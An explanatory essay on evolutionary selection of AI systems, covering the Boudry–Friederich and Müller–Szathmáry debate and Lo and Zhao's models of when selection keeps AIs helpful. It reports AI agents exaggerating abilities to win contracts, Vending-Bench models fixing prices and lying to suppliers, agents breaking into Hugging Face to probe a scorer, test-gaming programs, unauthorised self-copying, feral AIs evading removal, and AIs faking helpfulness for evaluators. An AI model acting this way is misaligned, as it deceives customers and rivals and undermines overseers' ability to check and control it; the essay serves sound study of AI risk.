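Pilgrim and colleagues never told the agents about the payments or gave them any feedback, so the agents could not have been scheming. The market that charged for tokens favoured prompts such as "You are a silent calculator", and agents that did less working out made more mistakes, although nobody had set out to reward wrong answers. In eight of the ten runs of this market, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

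Accuracy also seemed to improve in the control group, which had no selection. That rise wasn't statistically significant, but rewording may tend to make prompts more thorough. If so, the fines caused only part of the improvement to 94 per cent. The fall to 10 per cent is stronger evidence of selection, since the market would have had to overcome a tendency in the opposite direction. In the Price equation, this is a case where the selection term outweighs the term for changes between parent and offspring.

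This is the clearest demonstration so far of a population changing while the underlying model stays the same. It doesn't demonstrate dishonesty, because the agents answered badly without lying about it. The experimenters also removed an important safeguard by not penalizing wrong answers, whereas a real customer who checked the arithmetic would stop paying. Pilgrim and colleagues expect the danger to be greater where people can't or don't check the work, and they suggest testing markets that price both accuracy and tokens.

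Selection can also improve conduct. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) in which agents played a game about generosity. The more successful half survived each generation and advised the newcomers. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but declined among those built on GPT-4o. The experiment had no control group, so the advice itself may have caused some of the change. Still, the same rules led to different results with different models, which is a reason not to assume that competition always makes AIs selfish.

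In *Evolving Deception* (2026), Ying and colleagues had agents bid for contracts and rewrite their own instructions after reflecting on the results. The agents learned to exaggerate their abilities and won more work without becoming more capable. This behavior comes closer to the AI that does work worth 7 points and makes it look like 9. But each agent learned from its own wins and losses, and winning agents were not copied. The study therefore shows that deception can win contracts and that agents can learn to use it, but not that a population of agents would evolve towards it.

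### Competing vending machines

Vending-Bench, from the AI testing company Andon Labs, puts models in charge of simulated businesses. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the single-player version, in which a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers. Its score is its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run machines in the same place and can email and pay one another.

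In July 2026, the Arena brought together Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026). If every customer bought from the cheapest machine, Sol would give up one cent of its 65-cent margin to get all the sales instead of a third. The incentive is the same as in the two-firm game about human checks.

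Sol finished the round with about $7,400, Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200, according to TechFeed. One round isn't enough to show that cheating caused Sol's narrow lead. In an earlier Arena contest, GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 without deception, and misconduct did not lead to better results, according to Distill Intelligence's summary of Andon Labs' posts.

Misconduct has also varied between successive models. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel. Opus 4.8 had largely given up such tactics, but they returned in Claude Fable 5, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that it had a lower quote from a competitor, and it planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Developers apparently can reduce this behaviour,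 but the improvement may not carry over to their next model.

The Arena contests show how already trained models behave when their score depends only on money. They don't test selection, because no model is retrained or copied for winning. They also provide little evidence about disobedience, since an AI that fixes prices or deceives a supplier may be as loyal to its company as the one that ruined the sawmill.

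### What the agents wanted at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is harder to interpret. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in it during a security evaluation, and OpenAI afterward paused some of its training. METR concluded in an August report that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

That motive is consistent with training that rewarded high scores, because an agent that understands the scorer can do better on the test. The agents also went far beyond what their developer had authorised, which makes the incident stronger evidence of disobedience than a vending-machine price cartel. But the incident isn't evidence of market selection, because the agents weren't competing for customers and nobody was choosing which of them to copy.

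The incident also does not establish that the agents had a goal that would outlast the evaluation. An agent might investigate a scorer because it wants high scores wherever it works, or because it has learned a way of handling tests that it would drop in ordinary work. Researchers could try to tell these apart by giving the same agents long tasks with no score and an unguarded opportunity to tamper with how people judge their work. If the agents tampered only when they expected a score, changing the tests might solve much of the problem. But if they tampered even without one, a company could not rely on them to behave well after deployment.

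## Human breeding of AIs versus selection outside human control

In the simulated market where agents became worse at arithmetic, the researchers decided what to pay for and which agents to copy. Farmers have the same kind of power over livestock, and have used it to breed animals much tamer than their wild ancestors. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich use this comparison to object to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine*. They accept that AIs may meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but dogs meet them too, and centuries of selection have made most dogs obedient.

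### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

Boudry and Friederich argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, which places populations in a *Darwinian space*. Each dimension measures how closely a population resembles a textbook case of natural selection in one respect, such as how accurately parents pass on their traits or how much success depends on those traits rather than on luck. Empires are unusual because strong ones grow but don't have clearly separate offspring. Most computer viruses are unusual because they make copies without any source of new variation.

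AI development differs from textbook natural selection partly in where variation comes from. Animals and plants vary through mutation and the mixing of genes, though their cells copy DNA very accurately, generally making at most one lasting error per ten billion letters. Computers also copy a model's files almost perfectly, so new variants mostly arise because someone decides to change something. Developers borrow ideas from rivals, so one system can draw on several lineages, and they can redesign a system from scratch, whereas natural selection mostly takes small steps. Most importantly, developers can predict some effects of a change before they make it, and they choose which systems to keep.

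Boudry and Friederich think borrowing and large leaps weaken natural selection, but neither is very reassuring. Bacteria also pass genes between lineages, which helps antibiotic resistance spread. If a ruthless way of negotiating made one furniture maker's AI more profitable, every rival could copy it into its own AI within months. A complete redesign can also introduce a dangerous trait all at once, without slightly worse versions appearing first as a warning. Boudry and Friederich's case therefore depends mainly on the foresight of the people doing the selecting.

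Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference doesn't affect whether selection occurs, but they think it is crucial to which traits result. They accuse Hendrycks of changing definitions by showing that AIs will undergo selection in the broad sense, which includes dog breeding, and then predicting the selfishness typical of blind selection in the wild.

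### Breeding for docility

Boudry and Friederich call a population *domesticated* if people control its reproduction, and say it *goes feral* if it escapes that control. Many house cats are only partly domesticated because they choose their own mates. Dog breeders have often killed aggressive animals or stopped them from breeding. The dogs faced severe competition to reproduce, but the meek ones won. AI developers have the same control, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself.

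Domesticated animals can be dangerous. Some breeders have selected dogs for viciousness, and an army could do the same with AI weapons, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge. The purchasing AI that ruins the sawmill is also fully domesticated, since it does so on its owner's orders.

Biologists also disagree about whether domestication requires human control. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) argue in *A universally applicable definition for domestication* that domestic species have emerged from a wider variety of relationships with people than human control alone, and that no earlier definition reliably separates domestic populations from others. Boudry and Friederich accept that domestication comes in degrees. But if animals can become domestic without anyone controlling their breeding, losing control of AI reproduction may be less decisive than their argument suggests.

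### What buyers reward and what they can see

Buyers seem to want docile AI. As Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, companies, regulators and consumers all push developers towards helpful and cooperative systems, so strongly that the systems become overcautious and flatter their users. He also cites the writer Will Rinehart, who argues that competition has led companies to build better alignment tools and that newer models score better on alignment tests.

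However, a docile AI may harm other people if its customer tells it to. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted a more obedient AI and turned to other suppliers. If many buyers do the same, breeding for docility will remove the refusals that protect everyone else.

Buyers may also be unable to tell real docility from a convincing appearance of it. *The artificial life lesson* describes how GenProg, a system that evolves changes to computer programs, exploited the tests used to score them. One test checked whether a program's output was in sorted order. GenProg changed the program to return an empty list, which contained nothing out of order. In another experiment, the test compared a program's output with a file containing the right answer. GenProg produced a program that deleted the file, after which every program got a perfect score. People controlled which programs survived,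 but they selected for behavior they didn't want.

This affects Boudry and Friederich's answer to the problem of deception. They accept that a selfish AI that understood its situation could pretend to be docile, but they object that this argument assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. For natural selection to produce that selfishness, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without the designers ever responding effectively. They see no compelling reason to expect that.

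The circularity they describe is real, but GenProg's programs had no motives to hide. A flawed test is enough to make a misleading variant spread. But such a test selects for the ability to pass it, and GenProg's results give no reason to think that a desire for power would come with that ability.

### Aeroplanes and reactors

Competition can also make a technology safer. Airlines investigate accidents thoroughly and publish their safety records because passengers care about crashes. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, the airline's security failures led to expensive legal settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths for the energy it produces, although critics once predicted that competition between suppliers would erode safety standards. Boudry and Friederich conclude that competition needn't favour dangerous designs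 if consumer preferences, regulation and liability reward safe ones.

That condition is much easier to meet in aviation. An airline's own customers suffer when its plane crashes, whereas the sawmill isn't the furniture maker's customer. The nuclear case shows mainly that governments can make a whole industry pay for safety. Boudry and Friederich themselves cite analysts who think regulation became so strict that it held nuclear energy back. Suppliers might not have accepted the cost of such strict regulation if each had been free to avoid it.

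Boudry and Friederich add two reasons why AI may be harder to regulate than nuclear reactors. Reactor inspectors can concentrate on known failures, such as a loss of coolant, but general-purpose AI could cause harm in too many ways to list in advance. Its developers also don't fully understand how it works inside. In reply to the second concern, they point out that breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing about DNA, though they acknowledge that breeding sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

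### Breeders and ecosystems

The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels gave a more worried account in *PNAS* in April 2026. Their paper, *Evolvable AI*, is about AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. In a *breeder* scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In an *ecosystem* scenario, AIs reproduce in an open environment, and whatever traits help them survive and spread there become more common.

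Digital evolution has produced examples of both kinds of selection. Tierra is a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, without anyone choosing the winners. Over many generations it has produced parasites, parasites that exploit other parasites, deception and arms races. In the more recent Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), AI coding agents rewrite their own code. Müller and colleagues think techniques like this are bringing AI development closer to an ecosystem. Boudry disagrees, because an agent's chance of having offspring depends mainly on its score on two sets of coding problems that people selected.

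The comparison is easier to follow if one separates the source of new variants from whatever decides which of them get copied.

| Population | Where new variants come from | What decides which get copied |
|---|---|---|
| **Dogs** | Mutation and mating | Breeders |
| **Commercial AI models** | Developers, with growing help from AI | Developers and customers |
| **Darwin Gödel Machine** | AI agents rewriting their own code | Scores on tests that people chose |
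| **Tierra** | Changes during copying | Success in getting memory and processing time |

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, AI designs the variants but people still control the selection, so Boudry is right that it isn't a small Tierra. However, it does remove one human task, and people could later let AI choose the tests too.

Müller and colleagues also think the comparison with farm animals is falsely reassuring. Farmers select for traits like milk yield or coat colour, which don't affect whether they can control the animal. Developers select AIs for cognitive capacity, which is what allows humans to control other species. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only move pieces, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face had skills they could use against their restrictions. They didn't need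 a desire to dominate anyone to use those skills.

Another objection is that many different people do the selecting. Anyone can copy and modify an AI whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are freely available. Even if the original developer selects for docility, a social media platform may select for engagement and a criminal for skill at evading filters. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry answers that thousands of independent breeders also produced today's dogs and crops, and that their varied tastes made the breeds more diverse. A wide range of customers should likewise reduce the chance that all AIs become selfish in the same way.

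Boudry's answer is persuasive for traits that only some buyers want, but weaker for traits that help almost any buyer compete, such as acting quickly without asking permission. Even buyers as different as a florist and an army may both prefer an AI that does this.

Boudry accepts that harmful products will result. Tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, and AI companies may do the same with their systems. He blames the people who choose such traits for profit, not evolution. He may be right, but users would still be worse off, without any AI having to escape human control. A market full of profitable but harmful AIs is therefore relevant to how obedient AIs could stop serving people, even if it isn't truly Darwinian.

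### The exchange in *PNAS*

In July 2026, *PNAS* published Boudry's letter "Domesticated, not feral" with a response by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), *Reply to Boudry*. The response begins with the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Since some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, the three scientists argue that governments should plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

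Boudry responded in *What Does AI Want?* that banning a technology also does harm. In 2021, Denmark and other countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine because of rare blood clots, although Covid caused far more of them. He accepts that a catastrophic and irreversible danger might justify special caution, but he doubts that AI experts know enough about how goals arise in living things to judge whether AI poses such a danger.

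Müller and colleagues also argue that people will have to judge complex AIs by their outward behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find. Boudry concedes this and again replies that breeders have always worked this way. But a breeder who overlooks one bad-tempered puppy in 10,000 has one dangerous dog, whereas a developer who overlooks a fault that appears in one situation in 10,000 leaves it in every copy of the model. Millions of users may then create that situation many times a day.

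They disagree most sharply about deception. Müller and colleagues think a deceptive AI could gain leverage over people and use it to expand its abilities, including its ability to reproduce. Boudry argues that language models only appear to deceive. A moth with misleading wing patterns comes from a lineage that survived because the patterns fooled predators, whereas a language model imitates deceptive people in its training data, and he claims that its future spread does not depend on whether the deception succeeds.

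This claim is too strong for an AI that has to win customers. In *Evolving Deception*, agents that exaggerated their abilities won more contracts. If buyers then chose those agents again and developers copied them, the agents' spread would depend on successful deception, just as Boudry describes for moths. He is more convincing about current conditions, where developers who discover deceptive behaviour usually try to train it out, so being caught is a disadvantage.

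### When AIs choose their own successors

Even if people lost control of AI reproduction, evolution would not necessarily be blind. Boudry and Friederich expect that an AI capable of redesigning itself would plan its successors, and they see no reason why this would produce more selfishness than human breeding does. This is a fair answer to Hendrycks, but people would still not be in control, and the result would depend on the standard the AIs used to judge their successors.

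In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) compare three ways a population can adapt after its environment changes. In Darwinian evolution, individuals keep the behaviour they inherit, and selection alters only how common each behaviour is. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned. In *agent-directed evolution*, individuals generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. If learning works well enough, agent-directed evolution is the fastest and Darwinian evolution the slowest.

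Suppose a lineage of purchasing AIs must buy either oak or ash each season before anyone knows which will sell. Oak sells in 80 per cent of seasons. Companies drop the AIs that bought the wrong wood and copy those that bought the right one. If every AI bought oak, the first season for ash would wipe out the lineage. In Lo and Zhao's model, the lineage grows fastest in the long run if 80 per cent of its AIs buy oak. If a share *f* buys oak instead, its expected logarithmic growth each season falls by

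0.8 ln(0.8/*f*) + 0.2 ln(0.2/(1 − *f*)).

When *f* is 75 per cent, this reduces the lineage by less than 1 per cent each season. Now suppose the AIs test their variants by a faulty standard under which 60 per cent is ideal. As they move from 75 per cent to 60, their test scores keep improving, but the real loss rises to about 9 per cent a season.

Testing more variants leads to the wrong answer sooner. Lo and Zhao find that in the most favourable case, the speedup is roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of variants, so testing 100 adds about twice as much speed as testing 10. On harder problems, extra variants add less speed, and the speedup approaches a limit.

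In this model, selection by real results can eventually correct the population's behaviour, though perhaps slowly. That is encouraging if the AIs' success in the market depends on serving people well. But if a lineage can grow by harming outsiders or misleading its owners, selection by results won't correct the harm. People would then need tests that the AIs didn't design, run often enough to keep up.

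### If some AIs go feral

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which AIs reproduce without supervision and compete for computing power and money over many generations. They think such AIs could come to seek dominance and resist anyone who tried to switch them off. Boudry thinks an accident or a malicious person will probably release such AIs eventually, and he supports a ban on releasing them.

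Müller and colleagues warn that attempts to remove feral AIs would favour the ones that are best at avoiding removal, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose there are a million feral copies of an AI, and 100 of them can hide in an unusual way. A clean-up removes 99.9 per cent of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones, leaving about 1,000 ordinary copies and 50 hidden ones. A second clean-up with the same success rates leaves about one ordinary copy and 25 hidden ones, so the hidden copies have gone from one in 10,000 to 96 per cent of the total.

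But only 26 copies out of a million remain, and defenders who found a new way to detect them might eliminate those too, if the survivors multiplied slowly enough. Boudry expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted decades without a true catastrophe. He also notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, and he expects docile AIs to help hunt the feral ones.

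Boudry's comparison with parasites applies only while feral AIs need people, since a parasite that kills its last host dies too. He acknowledges that humans drove several species of large animals to extinction, but he points out that feral AIs would face intelligent opponents.

One of Boudry's readers gave another reason for hope. Feral dogs still wag their tails and rarely attack people because they inherit traits that breeders selected in their ancestors. AIs bred for docility might also keep some of it after escaping. That would give people more time, but by Boudry's own account, blind selection could remove the inherited docility over many generations.

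### Humans and AIs as one evolutionary unit

The breeder and ecosystem scenarios treat people and AIs as separate populations. The evolutionary biologists Rainey and Hochberg suggest in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) that the two could become so dependent on each other that selection acts on them as a single unit. Something similar happened when two kinds of microbe merged to form the complex cells that make up animals and plants. Biologists call such events major evolutionary transitions, and Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight in nearly four billion years.

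Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that for selection to act on combinations of people and AIs, children would have to inherit the interactions with AI that affected their parents' success. This could be simple to arrange by copying the algorithms from a parent's device to the child's. If families with one kind of AI then had more surviving children than families with another, selection would favour certain pairings of people and AIs.

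But a human generation lasts about 25 years. If developers replace their models every six months, about 50 generations of AI would pass in that time, so selection among AIs alone could change them long before selection among families had much effect. Firms might be a more plausible unit of selection, since a successful firm can open a new branch within a year, using the same AI and working methods.

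A merger could be good for both sides, and it would give AIs a stake in human survival. But Rainey and Hochberg don't promise that people would remain in charge. According to a statement about their paper published by idw, a German science news service, many of these transitions involved "a loss of autonomy", even though they produced more complex and stable forms of life. The descendants of one of the merged microbes still live in nearly all our cells, but they can't live anywhere else. People in a successful human–AI unit might likewise be numerous and well fed without being able to leave it or choose its direction. Rainey and Hochberg expect the outcome to depend more on governments and other institutions than on the technology.

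### How close AI is to reproducing without supervision

AI would move towards an ecosystem if it could design its successors, copy itself and pay for its own computers. Of these, it has made the most progress on design. Lo and Zhao describe AIDE², a research agent from 2026 that rewrites its own code and tests the results, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. In Continual Harness, another system from 2026, an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory while it works. These systems show that AI can take over much of the work of producing variants.

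In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues cite a 2025 paper as evidence that AI systems have replicated without explicit prompting, and a 2026 paper as evidence that models have made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They describe such copying as a possible route to an ecosystem but don't claim that evolution has begun. For evolution to begin, the copies would have to survive for a long time, pass on their differences and compete with one another.

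The break-in at Hugging Face was also a failure of control, but OpenAI could still decide which models to keep, just as a breeder can decide which dogs to keep after one attacks someone.

There is less evidence that AIs can support themselves financially. Models have made money in Vending-Bench, but those businesses are simulated and the models' owners supply the computers. Neither the reply by Müller and colleagues nor Boudry's two essays cite an AI that pays for its own computing with its earnings. Such an AI could keep running after its owner lost interest, so it is important to watch for one.

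Müller and colleagues want to keep AI reproduction under central human control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, says this control should be "absolute and complete". This would be very hard to achieve for models that anyone can already download. It would also give whoever held that control great power over everyone else's AI. A ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which Boudry also supports, would be less restrictive and easier to agree on.

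Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter in the same journal, propose checking each AI system for five properties:

- it can copy itself or start new instances
- its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions
- it can vary, for example by rewriting or retraining itself
- something such as sales or test scores favours some versions over others
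- it has access to browsers, cloud computers, robots or other parts of the outside world

They would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep records of each system's ancestry and to ensure that every variant can be revoked. Agents would need human approval to rent cloud computers or deploy themselves.

An ordinary coding agent may already have most of these properties. It can keep notes from one job to the next, revise its own instructions and use the internet, and its developer competes for customers. Some agents also start temporary helpers, which normally end with the job. Coding agents mainly lack permission for copies to persist and spread without a person's approval.

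A company could give its AI permission to copy itself without any AI escaping. If the furniture maker's AI has to wait for a manager's approval before it starts another copy of itself, and a rival's AI doesn't, the approval is one more human check that slows the company down. The directors might first let the AI start copies for a busy week, then let it keep the ones that performed best. The directors would make each of these decisions, but after enough of them the company would no longer be choosing which AIs it used.

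## A mathematical model of when selection keeps AIs helpful

Even if a company stops choosing which AIs get copied, people may still choose which ones to rescue when something breaks. Lo and Zhao model human–AI coevolution to ask whether that choice is enough for selection to favour AIs that help people. They find that AIs' dependence on people, which Butler expected to keep machines kind, isn't enough. People must also give more help to the AIs that have helped them. Their paper provides the kind of explicit model that Cowen said Hendrycks's argument lacked.

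### Helping people as insurance

The individuals in the model are AI *instances*, each with enough computing power to run one copy of a standard AI model. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year. In each generation, an instance is either *self-directed* or *aligned*. Self-directed instances put all their resources into making more instances, while aligned instances give up a fraction *c* of their resources to serve people, for example by doing public health work or maintaining infrastructure.

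Most generations are normal, but with probability *p* a shock hits every instance in a lineage at once, because the instances share weights, data centres and power supplies. For the furniture makers, a shock might be a security flaw that forces every company to take its purchasing AI offline on the same day. People then restore each aligned instance with probability *s* and each self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. The *targeting accuracy* *s* is 1 if people never make a mistake and one half if they choose at random.

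Human restoration gives an instance *h*ₕ successors after a shock. The lineage's ability to restore itself gives every instance another *h*ₐ. In a normal generation, a self-directed instance has *m* successors. The average number of successors is therefore:

| | Shock (probability *p*) | Normal generation (probability 1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| **Aligned instance** | *sh*ₕ + *h*ₐ | *m*(1 − *c*) |
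| **Self-directed instance** | (1 − *s*)*h*ₕ + *h*ₐ | *m* |

Suppose the chance of a shock in each generation is 2 per cent, helping reduces an instance's successors by 5 per cent in generations without a shock, targeting is perfect and there is no self-restoration, with *h*ₕ = 1 and *m* = 1.1. Averaged over generations with and without a shock, a self-directed instance has 1.078 successors and an aligned one has 1.044, so helping appears to be a disadvantage. But a lineage of purely self-directed instances dies out at the first shock, however large it has grown.

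The average is misleading because growth compounds. A lineage's size is the product of its growth in every generation, so over the long run the lineage with the highest average *logarithm* of growth outgrows the others. If a share *f* of a lineage's instances are aligned, its average logarithmic growth in this example is

*p* ln(*fh*ₕ) + (1 − *p*) ln(*m*(1 − *cf*)).

This is highest when *p*/*f* = (1 − *p*)*c*/(1 − *cf*), which simplifies to *f* = *p*/*c*, or 40 per cent. Over 100 generations that include two shocks, four lineages that start at the same size compare as follows:

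| Share of instances that help people | Final size, relative to the 40% lineage |
|---|---|
| 0% | Extinct |
| 20% | 0.68 |
| 40% | 1 |
| 100% | 0.30 |

Helping works like insurance. The lineage grows a little more slowly in normal times, but people will rescue part of it after a disaster. None of the AIs has to understand this or care about people.

### Why a benefit to everyone doesn't favour the helper

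Suppose one lineage of purchasing AIs spends 5 per cent of its resources on keeping the region's power grid running. The region prospers and trains more engineers, who can repair more AI systems. But if the engineers repair every lineage equally, a rival that spends nothing on the grid benefits just as much. The two lineages then do equally well in a shock, but the helpful one falls behind in every normal generation.

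If targeting is no better than chance, selection therefore favours no help at all, however large the benefit to people. This is probably the model's most reliable result, because it requires only that helping is costly and that everyone shares the benefit. It also shows something Butler left out, that an AI would gain nothing over its rivals by being kind to human engineers even if AIs depended on them completely.

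### How much help selection favours

When targeting is better than chance and people provide only restoration, Lo and Zhao find that selection favours the following share of aligned instances:

*f*\* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)(*h*ₐ/*h*ₕ)/*r*

Here *r* = 2*s* − 1, which is how much more likely people are to restore an aligned instance than a self-directed one. A result below 0 counts as 0, and one above 1 counts as 1.

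The first term is the *hedge*, the value of helping as insurance. It grows as shocks become more common and as helping becomes cheaper. The second is *leakage*, which reflects the human help that reaches self-directed instances by mistake. The third is *substitution*, which reflects the lineage's ability to rescue itself. With *p* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.05, the terms work out as follows:

| Targeting accuracy (*s*) | Self-restoration relative to human restoration (*h*ₐ/*h*ₕ) | Hedge | Leakage | Substitution | Aligned share |
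|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 40% | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| 90% | 0 | 40% | 12.25% | 0 | 27.75% |
| 90% | 0.2 | 40% | 12.25% | 24.5% | 3.25% |
| 90% | about 0.227 | 40% | 12.25% | 27.75% | 0 |

Selection thus stops favouring help before the lineage can restore itself even a quarter as well as people can. Perfect targeting would raise that limit only to about 0.41. Even if the lineage cannot restore itself at all, people must target correctly more than about 77.5 per cent of the time for selection to favour any help.

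If alignment research halved the competitive disadvantage of helping from 5 to 2.5 per cent, the aligned share would rise from 27.75 to 67.75 per cent, assuming 90 per cent accuracy and no self-restoration.

People can also reward helpful AIs in normal times, for example with extra computing power. If the reward is a fraction *B* of an instance's normal output, an aligned instance gains *rB* more than a self-directed one but gives up *c*. When *rB* is at least *c*, the aligned instance does at least as well in normal generations and better in shocks, so selection favours full alignment. At 90 per cent accuracy, a reward of 6.25 per cent is enough. Even a 3 per cent reward would raise the aligned share to about 65 per cent.

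This makes ordinary rewards look more promising than rescue, because customers pay for AI every month and disasters are rare. But the rewards have to go to AIs that serve people in general. If the furniture maker buys more copies of the AI that drove the sawmill out of business, that purchase counts as poor targeting, even if the furniture maker's directors are pleased.

### Three ways to lose the incentive

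The incentive to help disappears if lineages stop needing humans to restore them or if people stop directing that restoration well. Lo and Zhao show how selection could cause either change.

A lineage might invest in its own recovery, perhaps by paying for backup servers. In the running example with 90 per cent accuracy and *h*ₕ = 1, each unit of output spent on helping people brings in *r*/*c* = 16 units of restoration after a shock. If a unit spent on backups yields 15, the lineage does best by spending about 1.4 per cent of its output on helping people and nothing on backups. If it yields 17, the lineage does best by spending about the same share on backups and nothing on people. Total spending on recovery hardly changes, so anyone checking the lineage's accounts would have little warning that it was about to stop helping people.

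Human help per AI instance can also fall as AIs multiply. If a fixed number of engineers must restore twice as many instances, each instance gets half as much help, and self-restoration matters twice as much relative to human help. In the running example, a lineage with *h*ₐ/*h*ₕ of 0.05 has an aligned share of about 22 per cent. That share reaches zero once the AI population has grown about 4.5 times, even if AIs get no better at restoring themselves. The loss is permanent if the AI population can keep growing without human help. Otherwise, occasional shocks reduce the population, and alignment can return.

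This result depends on restoration being scarce. A software patch can repair a million copies as easily as one, as Lo and Zhao assume later in their paper. Dilution is therefore more dangerous when recovery requires new chips or an engineer's time than when it requires only a download.

Finally, people may stop distinguishing helpful AIs from self-directed ones. Checking takes effort, and everyone benefits from the helpful AIs it produces, including people who don't check. Suppose those who check direct their help with 90 per cent accuracy, while the rest choose at random. About 69 per cent of people must then check before average accuracy passes 77.5 per cent and selection favours any alignment. If fewer people check, their effort is wasted. If more do, checking can sustain itself, but only if the people who check get enough of the benefit themselves.

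Lo and Zhao treat checking as a trait that people inherit, so it spreads or disappears over human generations. This is the least realistic of the three mechanisms, because a company can copy a rival's auditing methods within a year, and a government can tax everyone to pay for inspectors. But the free-rider problem is real. A furniture maker that pays to investigate its purchasing AI also protects competitors that use the same model.

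### When penalties reward pretence

People can influence which AIs spread without waiting for a disaster, by refusing to deploy AIs that they judge to be self-directed or by giving them less computing power. Lo and Zhao model this as a penalty that removes a fraction of an AI's successors, and they compare four kinds of AI. *Compliant* AIs really help, while *self-directed* AIs don't and risk the penalty. *Display* AIs spend resources to look helpful, and *escape* AIs spend resources to reproduce where people have no control.

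In their example, compliance reduces an AI's growth by 10 per cent, display by 15 per cent and escape by 20 per cent. Evaluators misjudge 10 per cent of compliant and self-directed AIs. The numbers below show growth relative to an unpenalised self-directed AI, with the winner in bold.

| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.910** | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
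| 30% | 0.730 | **0.873** | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | **0.850** | 0.800 |

Selection favours compliance only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. If the penalty is lower, AIs do better by breaking the rules, and if it is higher, mistaken penalties harm honest AIs so much that pretending becomes the better strategy.

The upper limit depends more on how often evaluators make mistakes than on the penalty. If they made mistakes half as often, compliance would win at any penalty above 11 per cent. The limit also assumes that display always works. If evaluators caught display AIs at least as often as they wrongly penalised honest ones, honesty would always beat display because it takes fewer resources. The warning against severe penalties therefore applies when an AI that fakes good behaviour is more likely to pass than one that behaves well. This could happen if evaluators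 rely on a fixed test that AIs can learn.

Control also requires people who can manage without AI, and Lo and Zhao apply the same reasoning about insurance to them. If keeping independent skills reduces people's growth by 30 per cent in normal times, and AI fails badly in one human generation in ten, selection favours a population in which only a third of people keep those skills. As AI becomes more reliable, that share falls, and so does people's power to penalise AI. Hendrycks and colleagues reached the same conclusion by different reasoning when they discussed companies that forget how to do their own work.

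### After control ends

Suppose penalties succeed and every AI is helpful, but then people lose control over which AIs reproduce. If they now restore AIs at random, a fully aligned lineage shrinks by 5 per cent relative to a self-directed rival in each normal generation. After 50 AI generations, or one human generation, its size relative to the rival falls to about 0.95⁵⁰, or 8 per cent, of what it was. Control can change which lineages are common when it ends, but the self-directed ones still grow faster afterwards.

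The decline is much slower if people still target their help reasonably well. In simulations by Lo and Zhao, at least 87 per cent of instances on average were aligned during the first human generation after control ended, but in the long run selection favoured an aligned share of only 20 to 48 per cent. Getting close to those levels typically took 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 300 to 1,100 years at two generations a year.

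A government that checked on the AIs after 25 years would therefore find them helpful and might wrongly conclude that they would stay helpful. But developers would redesign their models hundreds of times before selection reached its long-run result, so the long-run share may be a poor guide to any AI that people actually meet. Fast selection, as in the simulated market where agents became worse at arithmetic within 25 rounds, requires much larger differences in success than these.

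### Whether some help is enough

Selection could keep AIs partly helpful and still leave people worse and worse off. In the model, each aligned act adds to human population growth and each self-directed act reduces it, and both effects increase as AIs become more numerous relative to people. If an aligned act does twice as much good as a self-directed act does harm, and AI influence can grow without limit, at least a third of acts must be aligned for the human population to survive.

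At 90 per cent accuracy, selection in the running example favours AIs devoting at most 27.75 per cent of their activity to helping people. If AIs can also outgrow people without human help, the human population shrinks towards zero even though more than a quarter of AI activity may still be helping it. For selection to favour a share above one third, people would have to target their own help with more than 94 per cent accuracy, well above the 77.5 per cent needed for selection to favour any help from AIs.

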